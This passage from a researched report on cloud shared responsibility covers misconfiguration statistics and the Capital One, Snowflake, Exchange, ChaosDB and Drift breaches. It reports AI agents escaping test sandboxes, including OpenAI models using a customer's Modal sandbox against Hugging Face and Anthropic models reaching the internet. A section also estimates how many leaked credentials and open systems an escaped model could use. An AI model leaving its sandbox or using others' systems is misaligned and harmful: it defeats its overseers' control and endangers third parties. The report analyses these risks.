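Critics say shared responsibility lets a provider choose an unsafe default and then blame the customer for keeping it. Kamp lists insecure default settings among the causes of risk that customers must manage. Google Cloud accepts part of the criticism, saying the model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes." Google Cloud's products change constantly, each has its own settings, and customers need a secure configuration to start from.

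Google Cloud's alternative is "shared fate", in which the provider takes a more active part in securing what customers build. It supplies ready-made configurations with its security recommendations already enabled, gives firmer advice, and helps customers obtain cyber insurance from Munich Re and Allianz. Despite the name, customers keep responsibility for their access policies and data, and the insurance is for risks that they "must accept", so Google Cloud does not undertake to share their losses. It also sells several of the tools it recommends. Still, a provider can take responsibility for defaults, as Replit does. It hosts apps that people build with its AI agent and lists "secure defaults" among the things it provides.

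Providers reply that only the customer knows what it intends to make public. A shop's website must be accessible without a login and a clinic's records must not be, yet the two can look alike from outside. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* notes that providers lack oversight of how securely customers use their tools, just as customers cannot see the provider's underlying security.

Providers can't tell which endpoints a customer wants to be public, which is a good reason to let customers decide but doesn't justify leaving endpoints open by default. If endpoints start closed, a shop can still open its website. Blocking outbound access by default is more disruptive, because many ordinary programs download packages and would stop working until their owners listed the sites they need.

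The objection may not fit the July case. According to Arkolith's *Modal Says OpenAI Agent Used Customer Sandbox*, Modal said that sandboxes are not publicly exposed by default. If so, the customer had opened this one, and a safer default alone would not have prevented the exposure. A warning or an account-wide rule set by an administrator might have.

### A lab and its evaluation partner

A lab and the outside firm that runs its tests can write their duties into a contract because they know each other, but no published agreement or standard appears to divide those duties. The closest of CoSAI's eight roles to the testing firm's is the data provider, which may supply evaluation datasets, but its responsibilities concern the quality, origin, privacy and classification of data. Someone applying the framework to a test environment could assign responsibility for the sandbox to the testing firm,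 as the provider of the platform on which the agent runs, or equally to the lab, which CoSAI makes responsible for validating its model's safety.

Anthropic's *Security model* offers a clearer template, although Anthropic wrote it for customers that run its agents in their own sandboxes. Anthropic secures the parts of the service it runs but does not inspect the sandbox. Whoever hosts the sandbox controls its outbound access. Anthropic warns that without restrictions on that access, a compromised tool could reach "arbitrary external hosts."

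Under that template, the outside firm in Anthropic's three incidents would have been responsible for the open internet connection. But the template leaves the sandbox uninspected, so the mistake would have remained. A contract for dangerous tests would need to specify who checks that the machines are offline, who can stop a run, and who contacts any outsider the model reaches. Anthropic settled accountability more simply by approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but it decided this after the incidents, and its decision does not bind other labs.

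## How common misconfigured and exposed cloud systems are

Shared-responsibility agreements make customers responsible for their own settings and credentials. Estimates of how often customers get these wrong range from about 4% to 99%, mainly because they are percentages of different things. Some researchers collect known breaches and work out how each one began. Others investigate or survey organisations that use the cloud, and a few directly count open systems and exposed credentials on the internet.

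### What breach reports count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon, a US telecoms company, collects them from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. More than 22,000 of the incidents were breaches, meaning confirmed disclosures of data to an unauthorised party.

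Verizon does not count potential exposure as a breach, so an open folder qualifies only if there is evidence that a stranger read it. Verizon has a label for intruders who take over one organisation's system to attack another, but if they took no data from that system, it would appear in the figures on incidents and not in those on breaches.

Verizon also defines misconfiguration narrowly, as putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls. This definition excludes an endpoint that runs anyone's code. Verizon counts misconfiguration as a type of error, and errors of all types caused 1,750 breaches, about 8% of the total. Misconfiguration was the second most common error, after misdelivery, such as sending a document to the wrong person. If each breach involved only one type of error, misconfiguration caused at most half of the 1,750, or about 4% of all breaches.

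The true share may well be higher, because Verizon records a breach as hacking instead of error when a criminal steals the data. Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* (2024), a chapter of an earlier edition, put misconfiguration at about 10% of error breaches after three years of decline, and offered several explanations. Many systems had become safer by default, and security researchers may have been spending less time looking for open ones. Criminals may also have started using the researchers' tools to find open systems, which would shift some breaches from error to hacking and could make misconfiguration appear to fall.

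The last three editions show large changes in how breaches happen.

| Edition | Errors of all kinds | Third party involved | Began with stolen credentials | Began with a software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25% | 15% | 31% | about 15% |
| 2025 | 12% | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| 2026 | 8% | 48% | 13% | 31% |

The columns for errors and third parties show shares of all breaches. The other two columns leave out breaches caused by errors or by insiders misusing their access, so they cannot include misconfigured data stores, however common those are.

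The share of breaches involving errors fell by a third between the 2025 and 2026 editions, but the number of these breaches rose from roughly 1,460 to 1,750. The share fell because Verizon nearly doubled the number of cases it collected, partly by gathering them in bulk from ransomware and extortion campaigns. The 25% share in the 2024 edition was also unusual. Verizon had recorded about five times as many error breaches as the year before, and it attributed at least part of the jump to new contributors. These changes don't show whether companies have become more careful.

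Changes of definition also explain some of the decline in stolen credentials as the first step in a breach. Verizon originally put the 2024 figure at 38%, then cut it to 31% after removing an overlap with software flaws. In 2026 it began to count pretexting, in which an attacker talks somebody into helping, as a separate first step. Without that change, the latest figure would have been 16% instead of 13%. Together, the two changes account for 10 of the 25 percentage points between 38% and 13%. Attackers also use stolen credentials later in an attack, and Verizon found them at some stage in 39% of the same group of breaches.

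The third-party column has grown fastest, but it is easy to misread because Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly. It counts breaches in which a supplier's product or software let the attacker in, a supplier held the victim's data, or a supplier's connection to the victim gave the attacker a route. A flaw in a purchased program therefore counts even if the victim ran the program on its own machines and neglected to update it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) acknowledged that not every definition would include such cases. Software flaws were behind 31% of the breaches in the narrower group, so they probably account for much of the 48%.

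All three relationships involve a supplier that the victim chose. The application that OpenAI's models used against Hugging Face belonged to a stranger, so it fits none of them. The 48% figure is good evidence that organisations depend on other people's security, but it does not measure how often attackers reach a victim through a stranger's system.

Most attacks on suppliers evidently do not lead to a significant incident at the organisations they serve. CERT-EU, which helps defend the EU's own institutions, recorded 178 cases of malicious activity against 90 partner organisations, and activity affecting another 32 service providers. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* describes one case in which the compromise of a provider with internal access led to a significant incident at an EU body.

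### When the categories leave misconfiguration out

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) mentions that cloud misconfiguration was not a category ten years earlier. A rise from zero in recorded cases over that decade would partly reflect the decision to start counting them.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still seems to have no separate category for misconfiguration. Among intrusions whose starting point it could identify, ENISA (2025) attributes about 60% to phishing, 21.3% to software vulnerabilities, 9.9% to botnets (networks of hijacked computers), 8% to malicious applications and 0.8% to insiders. These figures add up to 100%, so neither misconfiguration nor stolen credentials is counted as a separate cause. ENISA must have counted any intrusion through a misconfigured system under another cause or left it out of the calculation.

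Comparing ENISA's editions does not help much either. According to *European Cyber Threat Landscape 2026* (Hamlaoui, 2026), ENISA's total fell from 11,079 incidents to 4,875 in a year because the agency changed its method.

IBM's annual study can compare the costs and causes of data breaches, but it cannot show how common they are because it covers only organisations that had one. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). The breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, which excludes small leaks and the very largest thefts.

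IBM's 2025 report attributed 51% of breaches to malicious attacks, 26% to human error and 23% to IT failure, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity*. Phishing had replaced stolen credentials as the most common way in, followed by vendor and supply chain compromises. Human error includes much more than cloud settings, so the 26% is a poor substitute for a misconfiguration figure. It is also more than twice the 12% that Verizon's 2025 report gave for errors, although the two reports cover largely overlapping periods. IBM interviews a few hundred victims, while Verizon includes thousands of ransomware cases, which lower every other cause's share.

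In the 2026 edition's figures on AI, attackers came in through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service at about one in five companies that had an AI-related security incident (Joos, 2026, *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). Misconfiguration alone must account for only part of that fifth. TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* adds that, overall, systems on companies' own premises had more breaches than private, public or hybrid clouds. This doesn't show which was safer, because we don't know how many systems of each kind the companies ran.

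### What cloud investigators and surveys find

Misconfiguration looks much more important in data limited to cloud incidents. Google Cloud publishes figures twice a year on how intruders first got into its customers' environments. In *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #12 Is Out!*, Chuvakin quotes the results for the first half of 2025: weak or absent credentials accounted for 47.1% of incidents, misconfiguration for 29.4%, and compromised interfaces for 11.8%.

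In the second half of the year, attackers shifted towards unpatched third-party software, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026). This became the most common route, at 44.5% of incidents, a figure that Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026) also highlights. Weak or absent credentials fell to 27%, and misconfiguration to 21%.

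These percentages may rest on few cases. Another category, remote execution of an attacker's code, accounted for 2.9% of incidents in the first half of 2025. The four shares of 47.1%, 29.4%, 11.8% and 2.9% are exactly what 16, 10, 4 and 1 incidents out of 34 would give. The total could also be a multiple of 34, which would give the same shares. But if it was 34, the margin of error around the 29.4% for misconfiguration would run from about 17% to 46%, and the later drop to 21% could easily be chance.

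Even so, a share of between a fifth and a third is far above the 4% or less in Verizon's data. Google Cloud leaves out everything outside its platform, such as office laptops and misdirected letters, so cloud settings make up a larger share of the incidents it counts. It also records a misconfigured setting as the attacker's way in, whereas Verizon may record the same event as hacking.

Even within one publication, figures vary with the incidents they cover. Besides the 27% for weak or absent credentials, the same Google Cloud report found that compromised identities played a part in 83% of the cloud and online-software intrusions its investigators examined, according to Expert Insights' *83% of Breaches Now Tied to Account Compromise, Google Warns* (2026). The 27% covers only the first step into Google Cloud customers' systems, while the 83% covers intrusions on many platforms and includes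 identities compromised at any stage of the attack. Either figure alone could lead a reader to underestimate or overestimate the role of passwords.

Surveys by security vendors tend to give even higher figures. Vendors usually ask whether an organisation had any incident over a year, so a company with thousands of systems answers yes if one of them went wrong. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as an incident. People who have had recent trouble may also be more willing to respond, and a vendor that sells a remedy has little reason to correct for this or to publicise a low number.

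Many surveys also lack a comparison group. The headline of Joos's article comes from IBM's finding that 92% of companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems. That figure alone doesn't show that poor controls caused the incidents. If 90% of companies without an incident had equally poor controls, the 92% would be almost no evidence about the cause, though it would still be worrying because nearly all companies would have inadequate controls.

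### The 99% claim

People in cloud security often say that 99% of cloud failures are the customer's fault. That figure was a forecast by Gartner, a technology advisory firm.

Gartner has repeatedly predicted what share of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault. An early version appeared in its predictions for 2016 and beyond, which Solutions Review's *95 Percent of Future Cloud Security Failures Will Be the Customer's Fault* quotes as 95% through 2020. In August 2018, Gartner (2018) gave the figure as at least 95% through 2022. *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019), an article for Gartner, raised it to 99% through 2025. The article lists the figure among several predictions, follows it with advice to technology managers, and gives no data to support it.

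Vendors had a commercial reason to repeat Gartner's 99% forecast. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight* reprints a version that runs through 2023 to promote tools that check cloud settings. It also cites a Gartner forecast that organisations using such tools would reduce incidents due to misconfiguration by 80%. In Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021), Chuvakin, a former industry analyst, says of the 99% that "it feels right." His judgment carries some weight because of his experience, but it is not a measurement.

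The 99% forecast may have been close to correct, because it concerned customer fault, which is broader than misconfiguration. Under a shared-responsibility agreement, the customer is also at fault for a weak password, an unpatched application or a stolen key. Google Cloud says that the software attacks in its late-2025 figures hit customers' environments and did not breach its own infrastructure. Its data are therefore compatible with customers being at fault in nearly all cases, even though misconfiguration accounts for only 21%. Citing 99% as the share of failures due to misconfiguration overstates Google Cloud's figure almost fivefold.

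Unlike most vendors, Chuvakin also concluded from the number that if customers cause almost all the failures, something about the arrangement needs fixing, since cloud providers have more money, knowledge and staff for security than their customers.

### Counting exposed credentials

Researchers who scan the internet can count weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, which breach reports miss and surveys include only if someone admits to them. These weaknesses are just as available to a model that has left its sandbox.

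The largest regular count is of secrets in public code. Secrets are credentials that programs use to log in to other services. Developers are supposed to store them separately, but sometimes write them into code that they publish on GitHub. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such mistakes, scans public commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits in 2025. The yearly total was about 11 million in 2021 and has risen every year since. Over that period, the number of leaked secrets grew by 152% and the number of public developers by 98%, so the average developer now leaks about a quarter more secrets than in 2021.

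The number of leaked secrets counted depends on how the software recognises a secret. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025) gave 23.8 million for 2024, but the following edition gives about 21 million for the same year and calculates its reported 34% rise from that lower number. GitHub's *Understanding your organization's exposure to secret leaks* (2025) counted 39 million for 2024. The highest count is nearly twice the lowest, which makes a precise trend hard to establish, but all three are in the tens of millions.

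Developers leaked slightly fewer secrets per public commit in 2025 than in 2024. They made about 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, according to Wyldcode, which cites GitGuardian's report, and GitGuardian says commits grew by 43%. Commits grew faster than leaked secrets, so there was roughly one new secret for every 68 commits, compared with one for every 63 the year before. GitGuardian's figures show leaks growing faster than the number of developers since 2021 but slower than commits in 2025, so they only partly support its description of 2025 as a year when leaks outpaced the software ecosystem.

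The growth of AI has added to the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, according to Briefly's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. AI-assisted commits leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate.

Leaks affect a small minority of public repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and its history. GitGuardian scanned 69.6 million of them in 2024 and found a secret in at least 4.61%, or about 3.2 million. The latest share is 5.6% for public repositories and 32.2% for organisations' internal ones. Developers may feel freer to leave keys in internal code because strangers aren't supposed to reach it, but an intruder who gets inside can use them.

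### How long exposed keys keep working

A leaked secret, such as a key, is harmless once its owner revokes it, because the service no longer accepts it. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026. At that pace, owners would take more than seven years to revoke half of the remaining ones.

These percentages apply only to secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid, not to its total of 28.6 million, which also includes secrets that nobody has shown to work.

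Verizon's 2025 report gives a far more encouraging median of 94 days to fix a leaked secret in a GitHub repository, but that measures repair time after discovery in 141 cases. GitGuardian's data also includes keys whose owners never learned of the leak or did nothing about it. Warning them does not seem to be enough, since GitGuardian sent 1.9 million free warning emails in 2024. GitGuardian's four-year survival rate is more relevant to a stranger who finds an old key.

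Working keys vary greatly in what they open. In a separate set of 441,780 secrets from public repositories, Verizon found that 39% belonged to web application infrastructure. Two thirds of those were a type of token that websites commonly use to keep visitors logged in and that often expires on its own. Others gave access to cloud accounts, databases or the systems that build and release software. A count of secrets doesn't measure how much access each one gives, which can range from nothing of interest to a company's entire codebase.

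### Counting open systems

Researchers find open machines by trying addresses on the internet and recording which ones respond. Verizon's 2026 report describes a scan for obsolete wireless modems, which companies in mining, energy and utilities use to connect remote equipment. Between June and October 2025, the scan found 45,000 to 50,000 modems with a management page that anyone could reach.

The scan showed only that the modems' pages were reachable, not that a stranger could log in. Some of these modems have default passwords and others have known flaws that their owners never fixed, but to find out more, researchers would have to try logging in to other people's machines, which most avoid for legal and ethical reasons. External scans therefore tend to count systems that might be vulnerable, including some that are secure. They also miss systems at addresses nobody has tried.

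The modems matter here because attackers have been turning such devices into relays for attacks on others, according to Verizon. Replacing the modems is difficult even for a willing owner, since many are at remote sites.

Inspecting a cloud account from the inside can reveal problems that an external scan would miss. In one snapshot in Verizon's report, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on a rented-infrastructure service with multifactor authentication switched off. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. The share was only 14% on Snowflake, a data-storage platform whose customers had suffered a series of thefts in 2024.

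Verizon also tracked how long security problems lasted in suppliers' cloud environments. Half of the problems with multifactor authentication were gone in about a month, but roughly a third lingered, and only 23% of suppliers fixed all of theirs. Half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions remained after almost eight months. Turning on multifactor authentication is a simpler decision than cutting permissions. Verizon suggests one reason for the delay is that cloud permissions are so finely divided that deciding which ones are excessive is nearly impossible in the time most staff have.

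### One set of systems, several percentages

Much of the disagreement between these studies would remain even if all of them were accurate. Suppose 1,000 companies have 100 cloud systems each, and 1% of all these systems, scattered at random, are open to strangers. The companies suffer 50 breaches in a year, four of which begin with an open system.

Three correct measurements would give different figures. A scan of all 100,000 systems would find that 1% are open. In a survey, about 63% of companies would report having at least one open system, provided they knew and answered honestly. A breach report would attribute 8% of breaches to open systems.

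The real figures differ in the same way.

| Finding | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by misconfiguration | 4% at most | Breaches in Verizon's 2026 report |
| Began with misconfiguration | 21% | Google Cloud incidents, late 2025 |
| Had an administrator account without multifactor authentication | 37% | Organisations in one snapshot |
| Contained a secret | 5.6% | Public repositories in GitGuardian's latest report |
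| Still worked in January 2026 | 64% | Secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 |

Larger companies look worse in a survey simply because they have more systems. With 1,000 systems each instead of 100, practically every company in the example would have at least one open system, even if its staff were no more careless. This alone can make a survey's figure alarming when a scan of the same companies would be reassuring.

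A share of breaches can also understate how many systems are open, because it depends on what attackers choose to do as much as on what owners leave open. If ransomware gangs doubled their use of software flaws, the share of breaches due to open systems would fall even if nobody closed one. In the imaginary companies, four breaches came from 1,000 open systems, so the other 996 stayed open all year without causing a known breach. A model could use any of those 996, though they would not appear in Verizon's report.

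### What a model outside its sandbox could find

A model that has left its sandbox needs only one usable weakness, so the number of weaknesses within its reach matters more than the average company's standards. That number is very large. If only one in 1,000 of the secrets that developers leaked on a single site in 2025 worked and opened something useful, there would be about 28,600 usable secrets. If owners and providers then found and revoked 99% of those, 286 would remain.

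Developers leaked slightly fewer secrets per commit in 2025 than in 2024, but they wrote so much more code that the total number of leaked secrets rose 34%, or by about seven million. A security manager would be right to regard the lower rate as progress, but there were still more leaked secrets available to a model looking for a way into someone's system.

Attackers can exploit software flaws as well as misconfigurations and exposed credentials. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. One of Verizon's research partners found that about 184 million instances of these flaws, 35% of those it detected in 2025, were still unfixed four weeks later. Many are on machines that outsiders can't reach directly, so the total overstates how many an outsider could directly exploit. Even so, a model with strong hacking skills has more weaknesses to choose from than one that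 can only exploit misconfigured settings.

Several things reduce what a model could use. Some secrets are duplicates or test values, and some valid keys give access to nothing useful. A run may end before the model finds anything, and a wide search is more likely to be noticed. The model's route out may also reach only a small part of the internet. These limits could matter a great deal in a particular incident, but most depend on luck or on the lab's network controls and monitoring, and hardly at all on how well the average company manages its cloud.

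An organisation's own security standards matter more when a model is trying to get something from that organisation specifically, since a weak password at a clinic does not help it reach Hugging Face. But good settings may not be enough, because an organisation's users can leave their credentials in public, as some Hugging Face users did.

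## Who was at fault in major cloud breaches

Very few of the open systems and leaked credentials in the cloud lead to a breach that regulators, courts or outside experts investigate. When one does, the provider, its customer and any third party usually disagree about who was at fault. The best-documented disputes involved human attackers rather than AI agents, but the same question arose in the July 2026 incident, when Modal said its platform was sound and that a customer had left an application open.

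### Capital One's firewall and Amazon's design

In July 2019, the US bank Capital One announced that a hacker had stolen the personal information of about 98 million Americans who had applied for its credit cards. The bank kept the information on AWS. The hacker, Paige Thompson, was a former AWS engineer who posted about the theft on GitHub, where another user saw the post and told the bank, according to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*. Thompson took mostly names, contact details, birth dates and incomes, but also about 144,700 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

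AWS said that Thompson had attacked a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured. Thompson also used a well-known technique that tricks a company's server into making requests for an outsider. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued that AWS should have protected its customers against that technique, as its competitors had done several years earlier. They asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, to investigate. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes their statement that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft. Their letter cited a 2018 email in which a security expert had warned Amazon about such attacks and recommended measures that Google and Microsoft already used.

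AWS called the claim baseless. It said the technique was only one of many steps that followed the break-in, and that Thompson could have used other methods. That may be true, but a defence can be worth having even if attackers can eventually get round it, because finding another method takes time and may set off an alarm. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but would not comment on a possible investigation.

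In an earlier letter to Amazon, quoted in Compliance Alliance's *More US Lawmakers Questioning Capital One, Amazon*, Wyden argued more broadly that if several organisations "all make similar configuration errors", people should ask whether the technology needs to be safer and whether its maker shares responsibility. Prosecutors accused Thompson of breaching servers that held data from about 30 other companies, which fits Wyden's argument but doesn't prove that the companies had all made the same mistake.

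Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined the bank $80 million in August 2020. In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC found failures well beyond one firewall. Around 2015, the bank failed to set up an effective process for assessing risks before it moved its operations to the cloud. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and its board did not hold managers accountable for some of the problems the auditors did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order covered only the bank's conduct, so it does not show whether Amazon was also at fault.

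Consumers sued both Capital One and Amazon in more than 60 lawsuits, which were combined before one federal judge in Virginia. In September 2020 the judge rejected most of the companies' arguments for dismissing the claims, even though Amazon had only an indirect relationship with the consumers (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack*, 2020). The ruling could give some encouragement to people who want to sue a cloud host but have no contract with it.

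The ruling was only preliminary, though, and the parties settled before the judge decided whether anybody was liable. The judge had asked Virginia's Supreme Court whether Capital One owed the consumers a duty of care, but that court declined to take up the question, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). The consumers also said that Capital One had promised them in a contract to protect their information, an advantage Hugging Face would lack against Modal's customer.

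The settlement required Capital One to pay $190 million, according to MLex's *Capital One, plaintiffs suing over 2019 data breach reach $190 million settlement* (2022). That is about $1.94 per person affected, before legal fees, although people with provable losses could claim up to $25,000. American Banker reported that both companies denied all liability. A criminal court ordered Thompson to pay $40.7 million in restitution, and a judge kept that order when resentencing Thompson to time served and five years of supervised release, according to CyberScoop.

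### Snowflake's optional second factor

In 2024, a small criminal group stole data from about 165 Snowflake customers by logging in with real passwords, then extorted many of the victims. The group took billions of customer records, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that AT&T lost call and text records for about 110 million people, nearly all its customers, from a database that required only a username and password.

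Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, traced every case it handled to stolen customer credentials. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that malware had collected them from computers that did not belong to Snowflake. Nearly 80% of the accounts the group used had previously leaked credentials. TechTarget reported Mandiant's findings that the affected accounts did not require multifactor authentication, that some customers had not changed their passwords for four years, and that none of the accounts limited logins to trusted locations. Any of these precautions might have made a stolen password useless.

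Snowflake blamed customers for not using two-factor authentication, according to ITPro's *Snowflake data breach claims spark war of words over culpability* (2024). The company repeatedly said it had found no evidence of a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its own platform. It admitted that someone had got into a former employee's demonstration account. Snowflake said the account held no sensitive data and, unlike its corporate and production systems, lacked multifactor authentication, TechTarget reported.

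This explanation suggests that the intruder did not reach other customers through Snowflake's staff. But it also means that Snowflake considered multifactor authentication necessary for its own important systems while leaving it optional for customers who stored records on hundreds of millions of people.

US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley said that the poor protection of the hacked accounts seemed to reflect "gross negligence", and that Snowflake and clients such as AT&T had avoided taking direct responsibility (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal). In their letter to Snowflake, they asked why it had not enforced multifactor authentication and other basic measures for its clients (Blumenthal and Hawley, 2024).

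Wyden's argument about repeated errors is more persuasive here than in the Capital One case, because some 165 organisations had left the same protection off and Snowflake could have required all of them to turn it on. Snowflake said in June 2024 that it was developing a plan to do so, CyberScoop reported. The company could answer that login settings are the customer's duty under shared responsibility, and that each customer could have switched the protection on. A universal rule is also hard to apply to programs that log in automatically, since a program can't read a code from a phone. That is a reason to give such programs another secure way to log in, but neither point explains why a human user could reach millions of records with only a password.

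The criminal cases did not settle the argument between Snowflake and its customers, because their outcomes did not depend on who should have kept the hackers out. Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to conspiring to hack and extort more than 165 organisations, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The following month, a court sentenced a US soldier to 70 months in prison for stealing AT&T's records and hacking other telecoms companies, and ordered the soldier to pay victims nearly $300,000, Krebs on Security reported.

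### A key that opened almost every mailbox

In 2023, Chinese spies broke into Microsoft Exchange Online, a cloud email service, and opened the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Even a perfect password would not have protected the victims. The spies downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and private experts that investigated major security incidents.

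When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is. The provider signs each token with a secret key so that its other systems can recognise it as real. The spies had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could forge tokens without logging in.

Microsoft had created that key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Its staff were still replacing consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage. No automatic system warned them that an old key was still valid. A separate flaw made Exchange Online accept the consumer key for business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the spies access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

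The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It based this partly on protections that other major providers had and Microsoft lacked. Google relied as far as possible on tokens that it recorded when it issued them, so that it could reject any it had not issued. AWS signed each request so that it could authorise only one specific action. These competitors had learned from earlier attacks by what appears to be the same group, so the Board was not blaming Microsoft merely for failing to stop a skilled government.

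Customers could do almost nothing to prevent the theft, but the State Department discovered it in June 2023, when an alert its staff had written for unusual mailbox access went off. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who bought a more expensive licence. The Board recommended that all providers include such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

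Microsoft also had trouble notifying victims, some of whom ignored its warnings as possible spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email looked fraudulent and changed his password without using the link in it. He didn't learn that someone had been in his account until the FBI contacted him a month later.

The Board could recommend changes to Microsoft but could not fine it. It asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for reform and suggested that the company delay new features until it had made substantial security improvements. It also urged every cloud provider to be accountable for its customers' security outcomes, which goes further than most shared-responsibility agreements.

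### ChaosDB and the limits of a careful customer

Microsoft had exposed careful customers before, though nobody is known to have stolen anything in that case. In August 2021, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a flaw in Cosmos DB, a database service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and named it ChaosDB. The flaw was in a data analysis feature that Microsoft had switched on automatically for customers that February. It broke the isolation between customers and let the researchers obtain the keys to thousands of other organisations' databases.

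Those organisations had no reason to suspect the flaw and no way to repair it. They had not published their keys or chosen weak passwords, and many had never asked for the feature. Customers' settings could still limit the damage, as Microsoft said that databases behind a firewall or on a private network had extra protection.

Microsoft disabled the feature within 48 hours of hearing from Wiz and paid the researchers a $40,000 reward. It said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. Wiz thought more customers might be at risk than Microsoft had warned, because the flaw had existed for months. No regulator imposed a penalty that would help assign blame, but Microsoft alone was responsible for isolating customers from one another, so little blame could fall on anyone else.

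Microsoft could close the flaw for everyone at once, but it could not replace customers' keys for them. It had to email about 30% of Cosmos DB customers and ask them to replace the keys themselves. The mistake was Microsoft's, but thousands of customers had to help fix it, and any who missed the email still had a key that a stranger might hold.

Nobody knows how common such flaws are. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers do not always register a flaw publicly if customers don't need to act on it. This makes the providers' record look better than it is, while customers' mistakes tend to become public when criminals exploit them. This is another reason to doubt the saying that customers cause 99% of cloud failures.

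### One supplier's tokens and hundreds of victims

In August 2025, a hacker stole data from many companies through a supplier they shared. Salesloft, a US software firm, sold a website chat tool called Drift. Companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so that Drift could read and update them. Each connection used a token that let Drift in without a password. The hacker stole these tokens and used them from at least 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of records from Salesforce customers' systems, according to a Google Cloud advisory.

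Google's investigators estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, including security companies such as Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. Multifactor authentication on their employees' logins made no difference because Drift's tokens gave access without another login.

Google Cloud believes the hacker's main aim was to find more credentials. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests, which some companies save in Salesforce. The theft could therefore spread to services that had no connection to Drift. In its later review of the second half of 2025, Google Cloud described tokens stolen from outside software services as a means of large-scale, silent data theft.

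Salesloft hired Mandiant, which found that the intruder had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and had later taken the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Salesforce said its platform had no vulnerability, and Google agreed. Although Cloudflare had not caused the theft, it apologised to its customers and said it was responsible for the tools it chose.

Cloudflare and the other victims could not confine Drift, so they had to trust it in Lampson's sense. Only Salesloft could have kept the tokens safe, but the victims could have reduced the damage by limiting what Drift was allowed to read or by removing credentials from their records.

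### Fault and payment

The party whose component failed was often not the one that bore the cost.

| Case | Whose component failed | Who could have prevented it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | The customer's firewall | Capital One; perhaps AWS, through a safer design | Capital One: $80 million penalty, $190 million settlement |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | The customers' logins | Each customer; Snowflake, by requiring a second factor | Customers, whom the hackers extorted for millions of dollars |
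| Exchange Online, 2023 | Microsoft's signing key and token checks | Microsoft | Victims, in lost privacy; the Board could not fine Microsoft |
| ChaosDB, 2021 | Microsoft's isolation between customers | Microsoft | Customers, in replacing keys; Microsoft paid a $40,000 reward |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | The supplier's token storage | Salesloft; customers could have limited the damage | Customers, in investigating and replacing credentials |

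Whether a company pays for a breach seems to depend more on whether a regulator can fine it than on how serious the failure was. Capital One paid $80 million because it was a bank, and the OCC can fine banks. Microsoft received much harsher criticism from the Cyber Safety Review Board, for a failure its customers could not have prevented, but the Board could not make it pay. If liability encourages protection, as Kunreuther and Heal argue, the large providers have had less of that encouragement than their biggest customers.

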